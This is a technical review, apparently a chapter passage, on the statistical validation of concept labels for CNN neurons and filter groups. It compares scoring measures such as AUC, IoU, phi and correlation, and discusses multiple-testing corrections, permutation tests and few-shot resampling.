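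The same mistake can appear in less obvious forms. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) compared neurons' responses to 793 photographs with their responses to artificial versions of the same scenes. One of its tests used 890 pairs of values, so some photographs must have counted more than once. This repetition is unlikely to change the conclusion, because the p-value was about 10⁻²⁸. Neurons whose labels matched an object in the photograph responded more strongly to the real version in 66 per cent of pairs when the researchers generated the artificial image from a text description alone. The figure was 74 per cent when they also supplied the photograph. These differences are a reason for caution about using generated pictures to fill gaps in a probing dataset.

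### INVERT

Bykov and colleagues used the AUC in a labelling method called INVERT. For a convolutional filter, INVERT averages the activation map to get one number per image, computes the AUC for every concept and chooses the concept with the highest value. It can also search for combinations of concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as Mu and Andreas did with overlap scores. The Mann-Whitney test then gives a p-value. INVERT works without masks because it needs only a list of the concepts in each image.

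Their test on output neurons, mentioned earlier, gave these results in full:

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN | Segmentation | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Classification | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Classification | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | Classification | 19.1% | 86.9% |

INVERT did at least as well as Network Dissection in every network, but the large gaps for the classifiers overstate its advantage. Network Dissection's masks for them were made from ImageNet's bounding boxes, which include background around the object. The methods nearly tie on the segmentation networks, which are a fairer comparison. Output neurons are also easier to label than hidden filters, since training ties each one to a label on the list.

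INVERT's p-values can help identify a bad label. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a type of image network without convolutional filters in its main layers, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels INVERT chose all had p-values below 0.005. But even if none of the 1,473 concepts available for ImageNet were related to the neuron, about seven would have p-values below 0.005 by chance. The p-value of a label chosen by searching them therefore needs a correction for the number of concepts tried. The AUC also tends to be higher for narrow labels that fit few images.

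A wrong concept can also have a high AUC if the right one isn't among the concepts tested. INVERT first labelled a ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". Adding 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones changed the same neuron's label to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

### Concept Induction

The largest body of published tests comes from a group of researchers centred on Kansas State University. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, studied a ResNet50V2 trained on ten kinds of ADE20K scene. They labelled the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer near the output, where each neuron gives a single number and has no activation map. The method has four steps:

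1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and those that activate it to at most 20 per cent.
2. Use Concept Induction, a form of automated logical reasoning, to find a label that fits the first set and excludes the second. The labels come from a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories.
3. Search Google Images for the label, and run 80 per cent of the results through the network. The label counts as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of these images activate the neuron.
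4. With the remaining results, use the Mann-Whitney test to check that the neuron responds more strongly to images found with its own label than to those found with other labels.

Using new images in steps 3 and 4 is a real strength, because coverage, the score from step 2, is a poor guide. Coverage is the fraction of images that the label sorts correctly. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, the journal version of the work by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, lists labels for 50 neurons. The other 14 never activated. Every label had a coverage of at least 0.96, yet only 20 were confirmed. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images activated its neuron. Coverage is probably so high because few images activate a neuron strongly. If only five of 1,000 images do, a label that fits none of the images has a coverage of 0.995.

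The researchers later repeated the procedure on SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes, with a network called InceptionV3. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, reported the first results, and the study of real and artificial images reran the whole process:

| Study | Images | Neurons | Confirmed | Confirmed and significant |
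|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues, 2023 | ADE20K | 64 | 20 | 19 |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues, March 2026 | SUN2012 | 64 | 32 | 29 |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues, August 2026 | SUN2012 | 64 | 25 | 24 |

The method evidently transfers to a second dataset and network. The drop from 32 to 25 is less reassuring, since the data and the type of network were the same. The researchers attribute the differences between the two sets of neurons to retraining.

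The source of the labels also matters. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compares Concept Induction with GPT-4, a language model that received lists of the objects in the images, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on pictures and text to choose from 20,000 common words. It reports 19 distinct validated labels for Concept Induction, 12 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 had the most validated neurons, 25 against 19 for Concept Induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect, because it gave many neurons the same label. The better method therefore depends on whether the variety of labels or the number of labelled neurons matters more.

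### Tiny p-values and frequent false alarms

A confirmed and significant label can still be a poor guide to what an image contains. The table shows four neurons from the 2023 study. The last column is not from the study but is approximated from its z-scores, which measure how far U lies from its chance value. For m images with the concept and n without, z = (AUC − 0.5) × √(12mn / (m + n + 1)).

| Neuron and label | Target images that activate it | Other images that activate it | p | AUC |
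|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29, lid and soap dispenser | 100% | 80% | < 0.00001 | 0.80 |
| 43, central reservation | 98% | 85% | < 0.00001 | 0.78 |
| 18, slope | 91% | 69% | 0.021 | 0.60 |
| 0, building | 81% | 73% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Neuron 43 is active for 85 per cent of the images found with other search terms, so its activation is weak evidence that an image shows a central reservation (the strip between a motorway's carriageways). Its p-value is tiny because it usually responds more strongly to central reservations. Neuron 18 also passes the test, although its AUC is only 0.60. By contrast, neuron 16, labelled "mountain, bushes", is active for all of its target images but only 25 per cent of the others.

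The results on SUN2012 are similar. In the August 2026 study, a neuron labelled with a combination of "fence" and "central" was active for every target image and for 62 per cent of the others, again with p below 0.00001.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists these rates as the share of images with any activation above zero, which fits the 2023 study's other figures. The 2023 study itself describes "active" as at least 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, but its figures rule this out. The crosswalk neuron has a maximum of 10.90, so the threshold would be 8.72. If 91 per cent of target images had reached it, their mean activation would have been at least 7.9, but the reported mean is 4.17.

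A higher threshold removes most of the false alarms. Neuron 43 exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum activation for 58 per cent of the other images, 40 per cent for 20 per cent of them, and 60 per cent for only 3 per cent. The neuron will also miss more central reservations at these thresholds, but the study's table gives the target rate only for activation above zero. Thresholding at zero discards information, since neuron 43's Cliff's delta is about 0.56 for the continuous activations and 0.12 for the binary version.

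Some of the false alarms may be correct detections, because the researchers defined the other images by search term. When they test the neuron for "road", a picture found with "road, car" counts as an image without a road. Segmentation masks would show whether the concept is present in most such cases. Dalal and colleagues used ADE20K's lists of objects to generate labels, but state in the 2024 comparison that they did not use its segmentation annotations.

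### Adding an effect size to the test

In their November 2026 study, Dalal and colleagues used methods closer to those described here. They analysed convolutional filters in four networks, including VGG-16, and averaged each activation map to one number per image. They accepted an association only if it had a one-sided p-value below 0.05 and a Cliff's delta of at least 0.330 on images held back from the search for labels.

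Of 48,013 pairs of filter and concept, 22,332 were significant, and 13,164 of those also had a large enough effect. The second condition therefore removed 41 per cent of the significant results. How many it removed varied with the size of the dataset:

| Dataset | Images | Significant pairs | Also with δ ≥ 0.330 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 21,397 | 6,046 | 2,164 | 36% |
| OpenSprayer | about 10,000 | 3,888 | 2,195 | 56% |
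| Oxford-102 | about 8,200 | 5,274 | 3,107 | 59% |
| Sugarcane | about 3,000 | 5,482 | 4,057 | 74% |
| WeedCrop | 2,822 | 1,642 | 1,641 | 99.9% |

The pattern is consistent with how significance depends on sample size, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Many weak associations are significant in a large dataset, where only a threshold on effect size removes them, while an association in a small dataset has to be fairly strong to be significant.

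The researchers cut small patches from photographs of plants and used measurements of each patch's edges, texture and shape as concepts, rather than objects. Middle layers had the highest average share of validated pairs, 40 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the deepest layers. Part of this gap arises because the researchers didn't test every measurement at every depth, but the share also fell, from 55 to 34 per cent, for one family of texture measurements that they did test at every depth. Network Dissection found most object detectors in late layers, so the choice of concepts strongly affects which layer looks easiest to interpret.

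### From single neurons to groups

INVERT and the Concept Induction studies mainly test single neurons or filters, often without masks. Two searches of arXiv found no published test of association between filter groups and concepts read from masks, though one may exist elsewhere. Using a group norm in the Mann-Whitney test requires little mathematical change, and INVERT is defined for any combination of neurons that produces a single number. But nobody appears to have measured how well the test works for groups like those in NeSyFOLD-G.

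Fong and Vedaldi compared combinations of filters with masks, but scored them by overlap. Bykov and colleagues built six detectors by hand from labelled neurons. For "boathouse", they took the minimum of the rescaled activations of the boat, house and lakeside neurons, which had a higher AUC for boathouses than any of the three neurons alone. These neurons respond to different concepts, whereas the filters in a group should respond to the same one.

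The 2024 error-margin study by Dalal and colleagues is a closer match, because it combined neurons with related labels and counted a set as active only when every member was active. For skyscrapers, with activation above zero, the results were:

| Neurons | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
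| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Using three neurons together nearly halved the false alarms of the best single neuron in the table, but lowered the detection rate by four percentage points. Adding the fourth lowered it by another 15 points. False alarms would have fallen further if the neurons' errors were independent. Neurons 22 and 54 would then both be active for 39 per cent of the other images instead of 47. A group norm is less strict than this rule, because one very active filter can make up for several inactive ones.

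The study mistakenly interprets its false-alarm rates as the chance that a detection is wrong. That chance also depends on how common the concept is, as with the monarch neuron. The neuron for "buffet" exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum in 12.4 per cent of images without a buffet. If 20 of 1,000 images show a buffet, the neuron will produce about 121 false alarms. Even if it detected all 20 buffets, 86 per cent of its detections would be wrong. The correct figure is 1 minus the concept's share of active images, which a researcher can read from a concept table.

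The false-alarm rates also changed when the researchers moved from web search images to ADE20K images, after paying crowd workers to add missing object labels to 1,050 of the latter. The share of other images with any activation fell from 85 to 45 per cent for central reservations and rose from 33 to 40 per cent for buffets. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the set of images, and a researcher who labels groups on ADE20K should measure it again on the images where the labels will be used.

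## Choosing a score when concepts are rare, broad or nested

A significance test shows whether a filter group is associated with a concept at all. In a large dataset, a group may pass that test for dozens of concepts, so a researcher who wants to name the group needs a score that ranks those concepts. Several popular scores systematically favour labels that are too broad or too narrow.

### Three labels for one group

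The group in the bathtub example is active in 180 of 1,000 room images, and 120 of those 180 show a bathtub. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 images show a toilet, including 144 of the 180, and that 20 of the bathtubs are clawfoot bathtubs, which stand on feet, with the group active for 18 of them. All three associations have p-values below one in a billion.

| | Toilet | Bathtub | Clawfoot bathtub |
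|---|---|---|---|
| All images that show it | 400 | 200 | 20 |
| Active images that show it | 144 | 120 | 18 |
| Concept share | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Phi | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Coverage and IoU count whole images here instead of pixels, and the AUC uses the active-or-inactive column.

Toilet has the highest concept share because that score doesn't count the 256 images with a toilet where the group is inactive. Clawfoot bathtub has the highest coverage and AUC, although the group is also active in 162 images without one. Bathtub has the highest IoU and phi. It is the most useful label of the three because using it to predict when the group is active would give the wrong answer for 140 images, compared with 164 for clawfoot bathtub and 292 for toilet.

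### Two tests for a score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for these two kinds of bias. They started with a neuron and its correct concept, then damaged the concept's labels in two ways:

- The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until the concept is about twice as common, which makes it too broad.

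A reliable score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and counted only falls above 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90 per cent of cases in each test, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight set-ups, including hidden and output layers of image classifiers, detectors for features of birds, and the output layers of two language models.

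The paper treats the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so its terms can confuse readers. Its "recall" is the fraction of active images that show the concept. This is the concept share, which would be called precision if the neuron were the detector. Its "precision" is coverage. The paper calls the AUC used here for filter groups "inverse AUC", which measures whether images with the concept have higher norms. Its plain "AUC" measures whether active images have higher values for the concept.

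The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each score fell, averaged over the eight set-ups:

| Score | Name in the paper | Labels missing | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5 | 99.3 | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | yes |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7 | 99.8 | yes |
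| IoU | IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | yes |
| Concept share | Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | no |
| Concept-to-activity AUC | AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | no |
| Coverage | Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | no |
| AUC, as used here | Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | no |
| Mean difference | MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 | no |
| Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | no |

F1 is the harmonic mean of concept share and coverage. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The mean difference is the average activation for images with the concept minus the average for images without it.

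The precision-recall result needs care because the version that passed uses the concept's values to predict whether the neuron is active. When those values are only zeros and ones, the precision-recall curve has very few points. Someone with a table of group norms would more naturally use the norms to predict the concept. That version did well on real neurons but narrowly failed on simulated ones, because it often missed the extra labels when the concept was present in half of the images.

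Random deletions and additions may not closely imitate labels that are too narrow or too broad, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real narrower and broader categories. These came from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The same five scores did well. With real subcategories, the AUC fell for 54 per cent of neurons, compared with 52 per cent for random deletions.

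### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Take an ideal group that is active in exactly the 10 images, out of 1,000, that show its concept. Halving and doubling the labels gives these scores:

| Score | Correct label, 10 images | Too narrow, 5 images | Too broad, 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
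| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phi | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Concept share can't fall when labels are added, since every active image still shows the concept. The AUC's problem is less obvious. Once five of the ten labels are gone, the group is active for five images that supposedly lack the concept. But these are mixed in with 990 images for which it is inactive, so they hardly affect the comparison. If the concept appears in a fraction γ of the images, the AUC falls by

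γ / (2 × (2 − γ))

This is 0.026 for a concept in a tenth of the images and 0.00025 for one in a thousandth of them, which is too small to count as a fall in the test. The mean difference fails for the same reason. IoU avoids the problem by leaving out images where the group is inactive and the concept absent. Phi includes them but divides by the spread of both columns, which shrinks as the concept gets rarer.

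The results on real neurons fit this explanation. In the two set-ups with birds, every concept appeared in at least 5 per cent of images, and the AUC fell for all neurons in the missing-labels test. In the output layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1 per cent of the images, it fell for only 21 per cent of neurons. The AUC is therefore probably reliable for beds in a collection of bedrooms and bathrooms, but not for the many objects that appear in only a few images.

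A group with two meanings creates the same difficulty. If it responds to horses and dogs equally often, the label "horse" omits half of what activates it. When both animals are rare, the AUC for "horse" will be almost as high as for "horse or dog".

### Ranking labels for neurons of known function

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each score could pick out the right label. They used neurons whose function is known, such as the output neuron for a class, and scored every neuron against every concept. They then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. These are averages over ten set-ups:

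| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 |
| Coverage | 0.80 |
| AUC, as used here | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 0.70 |
| Concept share | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 |

The differences were much larger when concepts were nested. With the 1,000 separate classes of ImageNet, concept share, IoU and correlation all scored above 0.99. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, each with its own neuron, concept share dropped from 0.999 to 0.083, while IoU dropped only to 0.876 and correlation to 0.940. A score that works on a flat list of labels can therefore fail badly on a list with nested labels, such as "dog" and "animal".

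This ranking is less certain for hidden layers, where the correct labels are unknown. Most of the neurons tested were output neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden ones may behave differently. Their first experiment included hidden neurons but treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which gives IoU an advantage there. IoU also passed only on average. In the output layer of a network trained on scenes, its score fell for only 57 per cent of neurons when labels were missing.

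### Applying the results to filter groups

Oikarinen and colleagues did not test filter groups. Their theoretical results should still apply, because they depend only on activity values and concept values, and the norm of a group's activations can serve as its activity value. The percentages for real neurons may not hold for filter groups.

NeSyFOLD-G's labels are the most concerning. Padalkar and Gupta score a concept by its share of the active pixels in the images with the highest group norms. This score doesn't penalize overly broad labels. If the masks also marked every bed as "furniture", "bed" could never score higher than "furniture", just as "wheel" could never score higher than "car".

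Using only the top images makes the problem worse, because they don't show how often the concept is present while the group is inactive. The choice of images affects even good scores. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation from 25 top images and 25 random ones, the score fell for only 60 per cent of neurons in the extra-labels test.

A simple fix is to shortlist the top few concepts from NeSyFOLD-G, then compute each one's correlation with the group over all the annotated images. The correlation is phi if the group's activation is recorded as active or inactive, and Pearson if it is recorded as a norm. Both methods are published, but neither paper tested them together.

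The repair relies on accurate labels, because false positives can easily outnumber real examples of a rare concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had this problem when they asked crowd workers to judge images from across a neuron's whole activation range. Earlier studies had mostly shown raters only the top images, which again measures concept share. The workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, so a concept present in one image per thousand would get about 150 false positives for every true one. Labelling the full dataset would also have cost about $600 per neuron-label pair. They cut this cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and weighting the ratings by their reliability.

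Automatic masks can have a similar effect. Suppose 1 per cent of images contain a lamp, and a segmentation model finds all of these lamps but also wrongly reports a lamp in 1 per cent of the other images. A group that responded perfectly to lamps would then have a phi of only 0.71.

Spearman correlation is a poor choice for ranking labels. When it is computed across all images, most of its ranking of images comes from those where the concept is absent and the group barely responds, and the order of those images is largely noise. It is better suited to the narrower question of whether a group's norm rises with an object's size among images that show the object.

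Cosine similarity passed both tests, but it depends on the average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity's result in the ranking test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other score changed. Group norms are never negative and can have a high average. For a group with a mean norm of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an unrelated concept present in 80 per cent of images has a cosine similarity of 0.88. A concept present in 4 per cent of images would reach only 0.39 even if it predicted the norm perfectly.

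A good score must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough, as IoU shows. Suppose a group is active in 900 of 1,000 images. Walls are also present in 900 images but are unrelated to the group's activity, so the two coincide in 810 images by chance. Beds are present in 500 images, and the group is active in all of them.

| | IoU | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.82 | 0 |
| Bed | 0.56 | 0.33 |

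IoU ranks the wall highest because two common things often overlap by chance. NeSyFOLD's threshold can produce columns that are active this often, so phi is safer for ranking labels on whole images. Pearson correlation on the norms needs no threshold, but one or two extreme norms can distort it. If Pearson correlation and phi rank different labels highest, the researcher should look at the images with the highest norms before choosing.

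A high concept share with low coverage then suggests that the chosen label is too broad, and a low share with high coverage suggests that it is too narrow. La Rosa and Gilpin report the pixel versions of both measures alongside IoU.

### Setting a minimum frequency

INVERT, which chooses the label with the highest AUC, has its own remedy for narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues noticed that the best AUC usually went to a single ImageNet class, so they let the user set a minimum fraction of images that a label must fit. One neuron in a ResNet-18 shows the effect:

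| Minimum frequency | Label found | Images it fits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| not stated | recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.5% | recreational vehicles and trucks, but not pickups | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | public transport and motor vehicles, with exceptions such as cars | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The broader labels probably give a better idea of what the neuron has learned, but they are worse at separating its high activations from its low ones. Bykov and colleagues found the same trade-off in 50 neurons from each of four networks. Allowing longer combinations of concepts recovered some of the lost AUC.

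In the room example, a minimum of 5 per cent would exclude the clawfoot bathtub, and the AUC would then favour the bathtub over the toilet. But the right minimum depends on what the group responds to, which the researcher doesn't yet know. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1 per cent of the validation images, so even a minimum of 0.2 per cent rules out every single-class label, including the correct one for a neuron that responds to only one class. Correlation needs no minimum because it penalises narrow labels directly.

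### Testing a label on generated images

Another way to check a label is to make new pictures of it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Give the label to an image generator and make a set of pictures, typically 50.
2. Run these and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and average each activation map to one number.
3. Compare the two sets by AUC and by mean difference, here divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

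The procedure needs no masks, and it can test a label that is missing from every annotated dataset. For output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, the correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. This shows that the procedure can reject a label unrelated to the neuron, which is fairly easy. Telling "bathtub" from "clawfoot bathtub" is much harder, and both of the procedure's scores fail the missing-labels test.

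These scores are still worth using because some of the control photographs will show the concept by accident, and the procedure counts them as images without it. A score that is insensitive to missing labels does not penalise the neuron for responding to those photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest pairing such a test with one that detects labels that are too narrow. For example, a researcher could measure coverage on generated images and concept share on real ones, then combine them into F1. For a filter group with masks, the concept share on real images is already available.

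Kopf and colleagues used the procedure to compare methods for labelling hidden neurons. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT had an average AUC of 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, 0.44. INVERT's slightly higher AUC may come from choosing its labels by AUC, and CLIP-Dissect scored higher on mean difference. MILAN scored low partly because a label such as "white areas" is difficult for the image generator to draw. Many textures and materials that filter groups respond to would also be difficult to draw.

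The choice of score can greatly change how a labelling method ranks. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tested four labelling methods on a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. One of them, Describe-and-Dissect, uses language models to summarise what a neuron's top images show. It tied for last place by AUC on generated images but came first by correlation on real images, where an image-and-text model scored how well each image matched the label. They also note that the AUC often reaches its ceiling, so it can't separate good labels from slightly better ones. Both *LINE* and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) report a correlation on real images as well as the AUC on generated ones.

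## Controlling false findings and measuring stability

Testing 512 filter groups in a layer against 100 concepts requires 51,200 tests. Even if no group were related to any concept, about 2,560 of these tests would give a p-value below 0.05. That is an average of five false labels per group, many of which would look plausible.

Brain-imaging researchers ran into the same problem earlier. In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Parts of the fish's brain seemed to respond when they didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the scan and evidently takes its title from it.

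### Two standard corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 51,200, or about one in a million. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding, at or below 5 per cent, however the tests are related.

The correction causes some real associations to fail the test. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) explains that the correction has to hold for any data, so it is often stricter than the data at hand require. For filter groups, the loss depends on the number of images. With 1,000 images, the correction raises the smallest phi that passes a chi-squared test from 0.06 to 0.15. With 10,000 images, the corrected minimum is 0.05, so the correction excludes only trivial associations.

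The threshold is hardest for rare concepts to pass. If a concept appears in two of 1,000 images, the best possible result is that those two have the highest norms, which has a p-value of 1 in 499,500. This is above the threshold, so the concept can never pass. Dropping such concepts before testing makes sense because fewer tests mean a looser threshold for the rest. LAMP, a method that Pellegrina and Vandin describe, does this automatically. The decision to drop a concept must depend on how often it appears, not on how well it scored.

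Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, from 1995, accepts a few false findings in return for more true ones. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Every p-value up to the last one within its limit passes. Here are the smallest six of ten invented p-values:

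| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.030 |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first five pass, even though the third exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni would accept only the first two. If 1,000 of the 51,200 pairs passed, the limit would be about 0.001, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's, and on average, up to 50 of those 1,000 would be false findings.

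Studies that label neurons often apply neither correction. Dalal and colleagues describe neither for the 48,013 pairs in their November 2026 study. Chance would account for at most about 2,400 of the 22,332 significant pairs, so most of the results are real, but perhaps a tenth are not. Their minimum effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.33, gives no extra protection when one side of a comparison has only three images, the fewest they allow, because any result with a p-value below 0.05 then has a delta of at least about 0.55. Chance is a smaller concern in the smaller SUN2012 study by Sen Sarma and colleagues, where 29 of 32 tests passed and only one or two would be expected to pass by luck.

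### Why the tests are not independent

Groups that share filters have similar columns in the activation table, and the column for bathtubs resembles the one for clawfoot bathtubs. If one group matches a concept by chance, the groups that overlap with it probably will too. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but it treats near-identical tests as separate, so it is stricter than necessary.

The false discovery rate is harder to interpret. Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence, but with 51,200 tests it makes each p-value threshold about 11 times smaller. Duplicates also distort the rate itself. Suppose 95 overlapping groups pass the test for "bed" because of the same few filters, and five unrelated labels pass by luck. Five per cent of the findings are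 false, which meets a 5 per cent target, but merging the duplicates leaves one true finding and five false ones. Researchers should therefore merge near-identical groups before running the tests, so that each set of duplicates counts once.

### A permutation test for the whole table

A permutation test avoids guessing how much the tests overlap. It measures how strong the best chance match gets in the actual tables:

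1. Compute the association for every pair of group and concept.
2. Shuffle the rows of the concept table, so that each image receives another image's complete list of concepts. Leave the activation table as it is.
3. Recompute all 51,200 associations and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Find the value that only 5 per cent of the recorded maxima exceed, and accept the pairs whose real association is above it.

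Moving whole rows breaks the link between the two tables but preserves the structure within each. An image with a wheel still has a car, and two groups that share four filters still share them. If all 512 groups were copies of one another, the Bonferroni correction would still divide the significance threshold by 51,200, while the recorded maxima would be those of only 100 tests.

The choice of association measure in step 3 affects which associations pass the threshold. With 1,000 images, the AUC of a filter group unrelated to a concept has a standard deviation of 0.02 if the concept appears in 200 images and 0.17 if it appears in three. The largest AUC produced by chance would therefore nearly always belong to a rare concept, and the resulting threshold would exclude many real associations with common concepts. Pearson correlation has the same standard deviation, about 0.03, for every concept,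 although an extreme norm can still produce a high value for a rare one. Another option is the Westfall-Young method, which records the smallest p-value in each round.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applies this kind of test to single neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. Its data are hospital emergency records, and its concepts are diagnosis codes at three nested levels, such as "cardiogenic shock" within "shock". The study compared 4,608 neurons with 660 codes, about three million pairs. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons had a significant association. Applying the same shuffle to filter groups and masks is a new combination but needs no new mathematics.

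An earlier study, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), calculates p-values from a formula instead. The formula assumes that scores are independent across neurons and across concepts, which would be false for groups that share filters. The study tests both the strength of an association and its specificity, then takes the smaller of the two p-values and adjusts it for the number of tests. A neuron-concept pair can therefore pass on only one of the two measures. Requiring both would mean using the larger p-value.

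Shuffling all the images removes every link between the tables, including the link between bathtubs and bathrooms, so a group of filters that responds to taps can still be mislabelled "bathtub". Shuffling only within each type of scene partly solves this problem.

### Fewer rounds with few-shot resampling

Shuffling a correlation table a thousand times takes at most a minute, but it takes far longer if each round includes a search, such as one through every combination of concepts joined by AND and OR. Pellegrina and Vandin designed few-shot resampling for such searches, and it needs only about ten rounds.

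The method measures an association by the share of images where both things occur, minus the share expected by chance. For the bathtub group from the earlier example, this is 0.12 − 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.084. In each round, the method gives every image a new random label, "bathtub" with probability 0.2, and records the largest association for any group. It then averages these maxima and adds a safety margin:

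threshold = average maximum + √(2ω ln(4/δ) / m) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2cm))

Here m is the number of images, c is the number of rounds, δ is the permitted family-wise error rate, and ω is at most μ(1 − μ), where μ is the share of images with the label.

Ten rounds are enough because an average is much easier to estimate than the top 5 per cent of a distribution. With only ten ordinary permutations, even the largest recorded maximum would be below the correct threshold about 60 per cent of the time. In tests on 12 datasets, few-shot resampling was about 100 times as fast as 1,000 permutations. It finished the hardest datasets in five days, while permutations would have taken about a year and a half. The two methods usually found the same top patterns, although few-shot resampling set higher thresholds.

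The margin is a serious drawback with small datasets. For 1,000 images, ten rounds and a concept in 20 per cent of them, it is 0.052. Testing 100 concepts at the same overall error rate requires lowering δ to 0.0005, which raises the margin to 0.075. If the other groups are about as active as the bathtub group, the average maximum adds roughly 0.016, bringing the threshold to about 0.091. The bathtub association of 0.084 would then fail, even though its p-value is below 10⁻⁶⁰. An ordinary permutation test would put the threshold near 0.02, so it is the better choice for a table of this size.

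Pellegrina and Vandin also applied their method to a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. They took one filter from the first layer and recorded its activation at all 676 positions for 10,000 test images. They labelled images of the digits 1 and 7, which consist of straight lines, as 1 and all other images as 0. For each position, the method searched for an activation threshold that separated the two labels.

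The filter was significantly active along a vertical stroke in the centre for 1s and 7s, and significantly inactive in two rounded areas beside it, where other digits have their curves. Pellegrina and Vandin note that this pattern isn't obvious from the average activations, and that turning activations into zeros and ones beforehand could hide it. The example shows that the correction works on a filter's activations, but it doesn't test whole filters or groups. The concept was also easy because it came directly from the classes the network had learned.

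### Which images can confirm a label

None of these corrections helps if the researcher uses the same images to choose a label and to test it as though it were the only candidate. Suppose a group of filters is unrelated to all of 100 independent concepts. The best-matching concept will have a p-value below 0.05 more than 99 per cent of the time on the images used to choose it, but only 5 per cent of the time on new images.

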